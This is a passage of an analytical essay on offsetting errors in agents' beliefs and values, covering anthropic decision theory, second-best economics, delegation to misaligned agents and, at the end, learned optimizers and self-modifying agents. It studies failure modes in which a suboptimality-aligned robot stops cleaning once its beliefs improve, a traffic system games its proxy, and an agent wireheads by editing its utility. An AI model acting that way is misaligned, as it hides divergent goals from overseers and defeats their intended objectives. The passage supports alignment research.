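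Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, judge agents by a third standard, which is whether they follow the *ex ante optimal* policy, the one they would have wanted to commit to before the problem arose. Here that policy is to take one box, and by this standard the causal rule costs its user $999,000. Causal decision theorists need not accept the standard. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a promise made in adulthood would not cause anything to appear in the box, so a causal decision theorist would see no point in making it. On that view, the causal rule has no flaw for the agent's beliefs to correct.

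For those who do accept the standard, there is a way to keep the causal rule and still take one box. Perhaps the predictor works by simulating the agent and watching what the simulation does. An agent looking at the boxes might then *be* the simulation. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. With a 50% credence in each, the advantage of taking one box is

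0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The argument assumes that the simulation cares about money that only the real agent will receive.

At these stakes almost any credence will do, because the agent takes one box as long as its credence in being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. The exact credence matters more when the prizes are closer in size. If the transparent box held $200,000, taking one box would still be better ex ante, but an agent with only a 10% credence in being the simulation would weigh an expected gain of $100,000 against an expected loss of $180,000 and take both. A credence of 50% gives the right answer whatever the two prizes are, so it fully offsets the decision rule's error in this problem, while other credences offset it only partially.

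### Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful driver

The figure of 50% comes from counting one real agent and one simulation facing the boxes. How to count them becomes controversial when the number of copies is uncertain. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

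*Halfers* answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she already knew that she would wake. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because only one of the three wakings she cannot tell apart follows heads. In general, a thirder's credence in being at a particular point is proportional to the number of times she expects to be there. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in the world self-locating, or *anthropic*.

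*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) studies a similar puzzle about an absent-minded driver. He wants to take the second of two exits, but the exits look alike and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. He cannot plan to act differently at the two exits, so his best plan is to drive on with some probability p at each. The expected value of that plan is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest when p is 2/3.

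Once he is on the road, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Under it, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so as a thirder he is 60% confident of being at the first. Driving on is worth 2 on average at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, so its expected value is also 1.6. If he thought the two exits equally likely, leaving would score 2 and driving on 1.5, and he would abandon the plan.

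Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this result holds generally. When all the decisions are made by exact copies of one agent, a causal decision theorist with a thirder's beliefs never has a reason to abandon an ex ante optimal policy. Such a policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it is content to do so. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the example was worthwhile but contained no paradox, because the driver faces different considerations when he plans and when he acts.

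### Which beliefs suit which rule

A *Dutch book* is a series of bets that an agent is willing to accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. In *Putting a Value on Beauty*, Briggs (2010) used two Dutch books to test all four pairings of belief and decision rule. In the first, due to Christopher Hitchcock, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses $5 either way, because after tails she makes the waking bet twice. In the second, which Briggs devised, the Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Again, she loses $5 either way if she accepts every bet.

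Beauty should be willing to take either Sunday bet, since the coin is fair and the bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive. The result therefore depends on how she values the waking bets, which are shown here without the extra cents.

| Beauty on waking | Even bet | Lopsided bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | $0 | −$7.50 |
| Causal thirder | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| Evidential halfer | −$5 | −$5 |
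| Evidential thirder | −$10 | $0 |

For a few cents, the causal halfer will take the even bet and the evidential thirder will take the lopsided one, so each is certain to lose $5. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer refuse both bets, and Briggs proved that no Dutch book works against either.

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer make the same choices because each accounts for the second waking exactly once. The thirder does so in her probabilities, by doubling the weight of tails. The halfer does so in her payoffs, because accepting a bet now tells her that she also accepts it at the other waking, which doubles what she stands to win or lose on tails. As in the exchange of probability for utility, only the product of the two affects the choice. A causal halfer leaves the second waking out, and an evidential thirder counts it twice. A causal thirder who is persuaded to adopt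 evidential decision theory, and changes nothing else, therefore becomes exploitable.

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty will certainly make the same decision at wakings she cannot tell apart, and that the bookmaker offers the same bet at each. Joseph Halpern had proposed a Dutch book against thirders in general, but Hitchcock showed that it works only if the bookmaker deceives Beauty by appearing only on Monday. If she knew that, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday.

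Of the two sound pairings, the halfer's is more fragile. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, a friend rolls a die to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. The colour is not evidence about the coin or the day. But if she sees red, she can rule out the case in which the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely cases remain, and the coin landed heads in only one, so the halfers' own rule now gives heads a credence of 1/3. If she still treats her choice on seeing red as evidence of what she does on seeing blue, her credence no longer offsets her decision rule, so she counts the second waking twice and accepts the lopsided bet. The thirder's credence is 1/3 with or without the paper, which Briggs counts in favour of thirding.

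### Responsibility and what the copies want

In *Anthropics*, Armstrong (2016) complained that philosophers had concentrated on the probabilities and neglected whether an agent's copies regard their decisions as linked. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers a Beauty who at each waking can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she will pay depends on both her credence and how much responsibility she takes for a purchase that both copies make. A halfer who takes responsibility for the whole joint result compares 1/2 × 2(1 − x) with 1/2 × x, where x is the price, and pays up to 67p. A thirder who takes responsibility only for her own share compares 2/3 × (1 − x) with 1/3 × x and also pays up to 67p, so an observer could not tell the two apart by the coupons they buy.

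Whether 67p is the right price depends on Beauty's values. If she is raising money for a cause, she will want her copies to pay up to 67p, since after tails the cause profits twice. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies, two copies that each gain 40p are no better than one, and she will want them to stop at 50p, as a causal halfer does. Briggs and Hitchcock's Dutch books assume that Beauty adds up her winnings across wakings, and Armstrong objects that they leave this assumption implicit. Halfing is thus a costly error for a causal decision theorist who values total winnings, but it exactly suits one who values average welfare.

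Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool here and proposes doing without anthropic beliefs. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* uses the ordinary probability of the coin, treats its copies' decisions as linked to its own, and chooses the best option by its values given that link. This repairs the decision rule, so the agent's beliefs no longer have an error to compensate for. The theory also gives answers in some cases where thirding fails because the expected number of copies is infinite.

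### Beyond exact copies

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem covers only exact copies, but most predictors are imperfect. Cooper and colleagues asked whether a causal decision theorist could find suitable beliefs for any problem in which other parts of the world depend on its policy.

The argument begins with a predictor that is right 75% of the time, so taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000. The agent can picture this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one chooser after heads (the agent) and two after tails (the agent and its simulation). A halfer assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation and a thirder assigns 1/3, and at the usual stakes both take one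 box.

They choose differently when the stakes change. With $400,000 in the transparent box, taking one box is still better, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both. The causal thirder expects that taking one box will gain her a third of $1,000,000 and lose her two thirds of $400,000, so she correctly takes one box. The causal halfer expects a gain of $250,000 and a loss of $300,000, so she takes both. With $600,000 in the transparent box, taking both is better, and the causal thirder does so. An evidential thirder would wrongly take one box, because she is two-thirds confident that the predictor ran a simulation and so overestimates how much her choice reveals about the contents of the opaque box.

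A harder example involves two sisters who have robbed a bank. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate with her twin, Theodora, by keeping quiet. Theodora decides twice, with a drug in between that makes her forget. Dorothea starts with 2 points, gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times, and gives up 2 if she cooperates herself. The twins reason alike, so Dorothea's policy is evidence about Theodora's. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

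F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times at each waking, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea, as a thirder, assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. The policy that is best ex ante, cooperating about 88% of the time, is ratifiable under these beliefs.

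Two other policies are ratifiable. One is always to defect, which is worth 2.08 points, against 2.19 for the best policy. If Dorothea is certain that she will defect, no single simulation can change a majority, so she has no reason to cooperate. The other policy is to cooperate about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 points and is the worst policy she could have. With these beliefs, a causal decision theorist can follow the best policy but won't necessarily do so, which means the beliefs don't exactly offset the error in her decision rule.

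A model built wholly from simulations exists only if the dependence is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues give a second version of the story that does not meet this condition. A medicine makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with a probability equal to the square root of that. If the dependence is continuous, an agent can approximate it with more and more simulations, and the best policies in the approximate problems converge on the best policies in the real one. But a series of approximations that oscillates enough can make almost any other policy look acceptable too.

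Their most general method, *generalised generalised thirding*, dispenses with simulations. The agent's credence in being at decision point s is

P(s) = ρ(s)·N(s) / (the sum of ρ·N over all decision points),

where N(s) is the number of times the agent expects that point to occur. The weight ρ(s) reflects how strongly whoever decides there responds to a small change in the agent's policy. A second function translates the agent's action into what that person would then do. When everyone is an exact copy, every weight can be 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary thirding.

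In the version with the medicine, suitable weights are 0.8 for Dorothea's own decision and 2 for each of Theodora's. Dorothea then assigns probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being her sister. If she is herself, cooperating loses her 2 points. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that both wakings end in cooperation by 0.2, which is worth 0.6 points. Her expected gain from cooperating is therefore 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6 of a point, whatever she expects to do. This makes always cooperating the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the best one.

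The main theorem requires the dependence to be differentiable, which roughly means that it has no jumps or corners. A policy is then ratifiable under generalised generalised thirding exactly when the ex ante value, at that policy, has no upward slope towards any action. The best policy is always ratifiable, because no nearby policy has a higher value. Other local maxima are ratifiable for the same reason. A minimum can also be ratifiable if the slope there is zero, as it was at Dorothea's worst policy.

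### Where no reasonable beliefs help

Suitable beliefs may not exist when the dependence is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that poisons a bottle of wine if there is *any* chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 point, abstaining 0 and drinking poison −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to abstain concludes that the wine is safe. Drinking would then gain a point if it is the real agent, and make no difference if it is a simulation, because the real agent will abstain anyway. Drinking therefore looks better, so abstaining is not ratifiable.

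The theorem rests on two requirements for reasonable beliefs. First, an agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and must think that its choice affects what that copy does. Second, it must give no credence to situations that cannot occur under its policy. Dropping the second requirement would save the agent in this example. If it thought there was a 2% chance that the wine was poisoned even though it never drinks, it would abstain. This would be an offset, a false belief that a designer had chosen with the stakes in view. The fix does not generalise, because Cooper and colleagues show that if a theory of belief ignores the stakes and still always permits the best policy, then in some problems it permits every policy that involves any randomising, good or bad.

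The results also depend on copies randomising independently. In another of their examples, an agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box its simulation of the agent did not choose. If the agent and the simulation each toss their own coin, the agent finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If their coins always agree, the agent never finds the money and should decline to play. But whatever the agent believes about the simulation's choice, it must think at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding the $3, so if it follows causal decision theory, it will pay to open that box.

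### Whether the beliefs are distortions

If the predictor runs a simulation that sees what the agent sees, half of those who face the boxes are simulations, so the agent's credence that it is one should be 50%. The agent that took both boxes had a sound rule and a mistaken belief about where it might be, so correcting the belief fixes the actual error. Much of the case for thirding also doesn't depend on its usefulness to causal decision theorists. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) argues from principles accepted by followers of the philosopher David Lewis's version of halfing, and concludes that Beauty's credence in heads must fall below 1/2 when she wakes. Others deny that betting losses settle what she should believe. A 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that a halfer may be open to a Dutch book without being irrational.

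Checking Beauty's calibration does not settle which credence in heads is right either. Over many repetitions, a third of her wakings follow heads, but the coin lands heads in half of the experiments. Briggs found the same split with the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. A credence of 1/3 minimises the total penalty if every waking counts, and 1/2 minimises it if each experiment counts once.

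The beliefs are harder to defend as true when nobody runs a simulation. A predictor that reads DNA creates no second agent who might be looking at the boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, since it matches the agent's behaviour exactly. They also forbid beliefs that depend on the agent's utilities, so nobody can use the stakes to choose a belief that gives the desired choice. If the twins wore shoes of different colours, each could tell which sister she was, although their choices would remain just as closely connected. Ordinary self-locating beliefs would then give a causal decision theorist no reason to cooperate. To preserve cooperation, Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own, so Dorothea would have to see her own red shoes and still think that she might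 be the sister in blue.

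## Economic and evolutionary models of partly offsetting errors

When no exact offset exists, a designer can still look for the best partial one. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, first in taxes and prices and later in people's errors of judgement. Their work is mostly theoretical, with little data to test it, but it explains how correcting one error can do harm and why a pair of offsetting errors can last.

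### The theory of second best

An economy does as well as it can only if it meets several conditions at once. For example, every price must equal the *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot be met, reaching the best attainable outcome generally requires departing from the others too. Meeting more of the conditions therefore doesn't guarantee a better result.

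*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) recounts Lancaster's own example, which has three industries. The first is competitive and sells at marginal cost. The second is a monopoly that charges more than marginal cost, and nobody can change its price. The third is a monopoly whose price the government sets. If the government set that price at marginal cost, the third industry's goods would be too cheap compared with the second's, and people would buy too many of them. The government does better to set a price somewhat above marginal cost, even though the goods are then too expensive compared with the first industry's.

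The theorem shows that when the parts of a system interact, we can't presume that correcting one error will help, though it doesn't imply that a correction always does harm. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies it to subjects outside economics, including the choice of moral and political principles. An agent's beliefs and values interact, so if its values are flawed and nobody can repair them, accurate beliefs may no longer be the best ones for it to have.

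### The best probabilities for an agent with curved values

*Second-best probability weighting* (Herold and Netzer, 2023) applies this idea to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses relative to their current position, and each further unit gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. They also treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Herold and Netzer asked whether this distortion of probabilities might make up for the distortion in how people value gains and losses.

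In their model, nature offers an agent gambles with one possible gain, x, and one possible loss, y. The agent accepts or refuses each one. Gains and losses are measured in expected offspring, so natural selection favours an agent that accepts a gamble whenever its average result is at least zero. If q is the odds of winning, such an agent accepts when

q ≥ y/x.

An agent with a curved value function v compares v(y) with v(x) instead. If it also perceives odds of q as w(q), it accepts when

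w(q) ≥ v(y)/v(x).

The curve distorts the right-hand side, so the agent may do better if something distorts the left-hand side as well.

The first proposition in the working paper, Herold and Netzer's *Probability Weighting as Evolutionary Second-best* (2011), says that an exact offset always exists if the perceived odds may depend on the payoffs. One that works is

w = q · (v(y)/v(x)) · (x/y).

Substituting this into the agent's rule gives q ≥ y/x again. But the agent would then perceive the same 20% chance differently depending on what it stood to win. The part of the agent that estimates probabilities would have to undo the curve separately for each gamble, which is hardly simpler than repairing the values. The published version omits this result and considers only cases where the perceived odds depend on the true odds alone.

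Under that restriction, the best weights overstate the odds of winning when a gain is less likely than a loss and understate them when it is more likely (Proposition 2 in the working paper, Proposition 1 in the published version). If a gamble breaks even on average and has a small chance of winning, its gain must be larger than its loss. The curve shrinks large amounts more than small ones, so an agent that perceives the odds correctly refuses this gamble. It also refuses some slightly better gambles that it should accept, but it never accepts a bad gamble of this kind, so raising the perceived odds a little can only help. When a gain is more likely than a loss, the agent makes the opposite mistake, and lowering the perceived odds helps. The direction of the best distortion doesn't depend on which gambles are most common, although its size generally does.

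### A case where the offset is exact

Suppose the agent values a gain or loss at the square root of its size. If it also perceives the odds as their square root, it accepts when √q ≥ √y/√x, which is true exactly when q ≥ y/x. The two distortions cancel for every gamble with one gain and one loss. The table compares this agent with two others that each have only one of the distortions.

| Gamble | Average result | Both distortions | Square-root values, true odds | Ordinary values, square-root odds |
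|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of winning 16, 80% of losing 3 | +0.8 | accepts | refuses | accepts |
| 20% chance of winning 16, 80% of losing 8 | −3.2 | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| 80% chance of winning 4, 20% of losing 20 | −0.8 | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| 80% chance of winning 8, 20% of losing 20 | +2.4 | accepts | accepts | refuses |

The agent with both distortions is right every time, and each of the others is wrong twice. In the second gamble, the true odds of winning are 1 to 4, but the agent with ordinary values and square-root odds perceives them as 1 to 2, a one in three chance. Its expected win and expected loss are then both 16/3, so it accepts, because agents in this model accept gambles they think break even. If the loss were 7, it would expect to gain but would actually lose 2.4 on average.

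The column with true odds is relevant to a proposal by the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues to help people picture small probabilities, for example as picking one ball from a swimming pool full of them. Herold and Netzer warn that correcting people's probabilities can be counterproductive if their values stay curved.

### When the offset is only partial

Herold and Netzer also proved that perceived odds can exactly offset curved values only if the values are power functions, such as the square root, with the same exponent for gains and losses. The server agent's values were linear (an exponent of 1), so the offset in its odds worked at any stakes.

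Suppose instead that the agent values an amount x at ln(1 + x), which is also a smooth curve that flattens as x grows. Take gambles whose true odds are 1 to 4. A chance of winning 4 against losing 1 breaks even on average, and the agent is indifferent to it only if it perceives the odds as ln 2/ln 5, or about 0.43. A chance of winning 16 against losing 4 also breaks even, but the agent is indifferent to it only if it perceives the odds as ln 5/ln 17, or about 0.57, so no single perceived value makes it indifferent to both gambles. At 0.43, the agent refuses to risk 3 for a chance of winning 16, although the gamble gains 0.8 on average. At 0.57, it risks 1.4 for a chance of winning 4, and loses 0.32 on average.

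The best compromise depends on how often the agent faces large and small gambles. An offset tuned on small stakes will make this kind of agent too timid about long shots when the stakes grow, even if the probabilities stay the same.

The working paper proves that when a gamble has more than two possible results, no weights that ignore the payoffs can exactly offset curved values, even square-root ones. Herold and Netzer therefore searched by computer for the best weights in gambles with two gains and two losses. An agent without any distortion earned an average of 0.2714. An agent with square-root values and the best weights they found earned 0.2707, only about 0.3% less.

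People also tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. In the published model, an agent that counts losses at one and a half times their value also does best with some optimism, so that a gain looks likelier than it is even when its true chance is 50%. Herold and Netzer first allowed only weights that treat probabilities above and below 50% symmetrically, which rules out optimism. For square-root values with this extra weight on losses, the best symmetric weights understated small chances of extreme results, the reverse of what had worked before, and the agent earned only 0.2555. When they allowed asymmetric weights, the best ones overstated those chances again and the agent earned 0.2705. A designer who can adjust only one feature of an agent's beliefs may therefore need to move it in the opposite direction from a designer who can adjust two.

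There is plenty of evidence that people distort probabilities, but much less that they do so because their values are curved. If Herold and Netzer are right, people with more sharply curved values should also distort probabilities more. Using other researchers' estimates for 45 countries, Herold and Netzer calculated a correlation between curvature and distortion of 0.23 for gains and 0.02 for losses. Studies of 10 and 16 people found correlations of −0.05 and 0.04. A study of 124 people found no positive correlation, but it measured how high people's decision weights were overall, not how they varied with the probability. Herold and Netzer call the figures for the 45 countries promising and ask for more research.

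### Why paired errors persist

The working paper suggests that evolution might add a second error rather than remove the first, even if ordinary values and true odds would serve an agent best, because removing the first might do more harm than good. For example, a brain with more accurate values might need too much energy. Two other models explain how a pair of errors could last even if nothing prevented evolution from removing both.

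Waldman (1994), in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection*, shows that sexual inheritance can protect a second-best combination of traits. Suppose one mutant in a population with square-root values and square-root odds has ordinary values and true odds. Its children inherit some traits from each parent. A child with the mutant's values and the other parent's odds will accept the losing gamble in the second row of the table, and a child with the reverse combination will refuse the good one in the first row. The sound combination can therefore break up before it spreads, even if it does better than the flawed one. Waldman used the result to explain why people make systematic errors, including the case of people who overestimate their abilities and also dislike effort more than is good for them.

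Engineers face this obstacle when they combine parts of different systems, but not when they copy a whole program. Some machine-learning systems have become worse when engineers improved a single part.

*Kludged* (Ely, 2011) gives an explanation that doesn't require sexual reproduction. A *kludge* here is a small adaptation that compensates for a basic design fault without removing it. Ely models a species that reproduces by copying and whose behaviour depends on many parameters. A mutation can change any number of them, so a jump to the best design is always possible. But a kludge, which improves behaviour by changing a few parameters and leaving the rest as they are, is much more likely. If the species grows more complex fast enough, a complete redesign becomes ever less likely, and behaviour can stay suboptimal forever.

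Both models describe what selection can do without measuring how often it does so. Ely's argument seems more relevant to software, because developers also often find it easier to patch a fault than to redesign the system around it.

### Correcting only the errors one knows about

Someone who corrects errors deliberately has an advantage over evolution only if he knows about all of them. Besharov (2004), in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, asks whether you should cure a friend of overconfidence. In his model, a person decides how hard to work today on a project that brings benefits tomorrow. This person overestimates what the work will achieve, gives too little weight to the future, and feels regret or satisfaction about how hard he worked.

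When errors offset one another, correcting every known error can make a good decision worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the right amount of work is 100 hours. Impatience alone would reduce it to 64 hours, while overconfidence and fear of regret each increase whatever the person would otherwise do by a quarter. With all three errors, the person works 64 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 100 hours. Correcting only the overconfidence reduces this to 80 hours. Correcting both the overconfidence and the impatience raises it to 125 hours, because the fear of regret has gone unnoticed and remains.

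Besharov points out that many combinations of three errors lead to the right amount of work, because the person has only one quantity to choose. An observer who measured each error but didn't know the right amount could not tell that this person was already doing it. Someone auditing an AI would have the same difficulty. The auditor needs an independent way to judge the AI's choices, because a list of its flaws doesn't show that it behaves badly.

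It may also be unclear what counts as an error. Besharov is confident that overestimating the results of work is a mistake, but admits that ignoring the pain of regret is more questionable, since the pain is real to the person who feels it. If avoiding regret is a legitimate aim, 100 hours was not the right answer. This is also why offsetting errors requires a designer's objective as the target.

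Besharov's paper is also a model, although psychologists have documented the kinds of error it describes. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) comes closest to direct evidence of offsetting errors. It draws on psychological research to describe two conflicting biases, which Kahneman and Lovallo trace to people's habit of treating each problem as unique. People make overly cautious choices because they overlook how risks even out over many decisions. For example, someone who takes a bet with a 50% chance of winning $200 and a 50% chance of losing $100 will lose money half the time, but someone who takes ten such bets will lose money overall only 17% of the time. People also make overly optimistic forecasts because they base them on their plans rather than on how similar projects turned out.

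An optimistic manager may approve a project that he would be too timid to approve with an accurate forecast. Research supports the existence of both optimism and timidity, but the claim that they partly offset each other is an inference, and the size of the offset will vary with the manager and the project. A firm that plans to teach its managers to forecast better might first want to check whether they are too timid when they decide.

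### When a misaligned agent is still worth using

Someone who cannot repair an AI's flaws or offset them well may still want to use it for some tasks. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should let an agent with different values decide for her. Their answer depends on the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its *reach*, meaning the options it has that she lacks. Greater accuracy doesn't cancel a flaw in the agent's values, but its benefits may outweigh the harm from that flaw.

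In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points. She always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob first learns one amount that the box does *not* contain. If he shared Alice's values, he would leave the box shut only if he learned that it didn't contain 8, and would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob either overvalues the contents by 4 points or undervalues them by 3, with equal probability. He earns her only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

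In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice leaves it shut, because opening it would lose her $12.50 on average. Bob again learns one amount the box doesn't contain, and he values money by its square root, like the agent in the table. He earns Alice $22.92 on average, so this time she should let him decide.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should use Bob even if he charges $50, and that his risk aversion protects her from losing $400. The payoffs they list support neither conclusion. Even if Bob charges the fee only when he opens the box, as in their calculation, Alice loses about $2 on average. Bob values money by its square root, which shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so he opens the box after learning that it doesn't contain $25, when it may still contain −$400. If he valued money as Alice does, he would open it only after ruling out the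 −$400 and would earn her $29.17 before his fee. His values therefore cost her about $6, and any benefit she gets from using him comes from what he knows.

Reach can also make up for misaligned values. Suppose Alice is offered three boxes, one at a time, and chooses whether to open each, gaining 0.67 per box on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, so he averages 1.9 over all five. Alice would still gain from using him if he kept up to 1.23 per box for himself. Even an agent that wanted to harm her would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best option. But greater reach may also give an agent worse options than she has, and then it may not be worth using even if its values are good.

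The condition for delegating every possible decision is much stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice should do so only if Bob shares every preference between options that she would have after learning his beliefs and values. Bob may know far more than she does, as long as learning what he thinks would lead her to agree with him.

Because the condition covers every possible decision, a single disagreement is enough to violate it. Suppose that, given what Bob believes and values in some case, Alice would want A and Bob would choose B. Someone could then offer Bob a choice between two options that match A and B in that case and are identical in all others. Alice would lose something from Bob's choice in that case, and his better judgement in other cases could not make up for it, because both options would give the same result there.

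The proof also requires Bob to rank events by likelihood as Alice would after learning his beliefs and values. In the model, Bob values a result equally in every state, so a choice between winning a prize if X happens and winning the same prize if Y happens shows which he thinks is more likely. An error in his values therefore cannot offset a mistaken ranking. The state-by-state weights described earlier could cancel such a mistake only because they made the value of a result depend on the state. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems built from neural networks rarely do, but expect the problem to be even harder with systems whose goals nobody can read.

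An agent that faces a narrower range of decisions can be safe to use even if it disagrees with the person delegating to it. In one example, Alice gives rain a 50% chance and must decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Bob says either 60% or 40%, and Alice knows that he is much too unsure of himself, because it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. If the ticket costs 90 cents and Bob says 60%, he refuses it, though Alice would buy it if she had heard him. Yet at any price, she does at least as well by leaving the decision to him as by deciding without his information. Alice could also safely give the agent with square-root values and square-root odds any gamble with one gain and one loss, but not every gamble with three possible results.

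## Models and tests of agents that learn more or rewrite themselves

Training can produce offsetting errors by accident. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider a trained network that itself searches for actions that serve some goal. Training scores only the network's behavior, so its goal may differ from the one its designers intended. If a network with a different goal behaves well in training only because of an error or limitation in its reasoning, they call it *suboptimality aligned*.

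### A robot that cleans by mistake

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. The robot mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt completely, so it cleans well and scores well. If it improves its model of the world after deployment, it will stop cleaning.

The robot may stop cleaning without warning. Suppose a room holds 100 grams of dirt, and the robot could instead spend its time on something that it expects to get rid of 20 grams of stuff. While it is 90% sure that cleaning destroys dirt, cleaning is worth 90 grams to it. At 30% confidence, cleaning is worth only 30 grams, but that is still the better option, so the robot cleans as thoroughly as before. Below 20%, it stops cleaning. Until then, someone who judged the robot by the state of the floors would notice no change.

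An agent with good goals that makes mistakes is a different case, because better beliefs improve its conduct. Here they ruin it.

The error can also be in how hard the agent searches. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach its goal in a simple way that suits its designers or in a complicated way that does not. At first the agent has found only the simple way. It has no false beliefs to correct, but given enough time to search, it will find the complicated one. A later essay, *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, which its author describes as a student's critical notes, adds new powers as a third trigger. In its example, a city wants shorter journeys, but its traffic system has learned to minimise the queues at red lights. That works while the system controls only the lights. When the city also lets it control the road signs, it shortens the queues by sending drivers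 on long detours.

According to the essay, a weakness in this story is that the city would presumably keep measuring journey times and correct the system. Someone could likewise keep scoring the robot's floors. But further training on those scores alone might restore the false belief about dirt instead of correcting the goal, since either would get the room clean. Training adjusts each parameter to suit the others as they are, so it can produce the kind of kludge that Ely described in evolution.

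Hubinger and colleagues mention that designers could avoid this by training one part of the system only to predict the reward and attaching a hand-written search procedure. Training would then favour accurate predictions even where a wrong one would have led to better behaviour. The predictions might still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

### What an agent uses to judge an edit

An agent that rewrites itself chooses its changes, so whether an offset lasts depends partly on whether the agent wants to keep it. Models of self-modification support only part of the argument that an offset is safest in the agent's values. According to that argument, the agent will protect its values because it judges every edit by them, but will see a distorted belief or decision rule as a mistake to fix.

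*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, with each action, both what to do in the world and which policy or utility function to use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, and the edit itself neither adds to nor subtracts from its utility. At each step it receives utility between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the value of later utility by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99, for each step it has to wait. The paper compares three ways in which such an agent might value its future.

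A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It therefore does best by adopting a function that gives everything the top score. For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it enter a command instead of a move. It could then set its own utility to 1 forever and would have no reason to play well.

An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if edits to itself could not change them. It is indifferent between good and bad edits, so it may damage itself by accident.

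A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it knows that an edited version of itself will act on the edit. It leaves the chess bug alone because an edited successor would play worse. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, every policy it later adopts will also be perfect by its original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had similarly shown that an agent that edits itself only when it expects a definite gain will change neither its utility function nor its discount rate.

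### Which offsets would last

An agent that can rewrite itself protects its discount rate, even though how far ahead it looks is part of its decision rule, because it uses its current rate to weigh the consequences of any edit. It also protects its beliefs, because it uses them to predict what an edit will do, and they look true when judged by themselves. A realistic agent will remove only what it judges to make its choices worse, such as the server agent's rule against installing a patch unless it expects a gain of at least 5.

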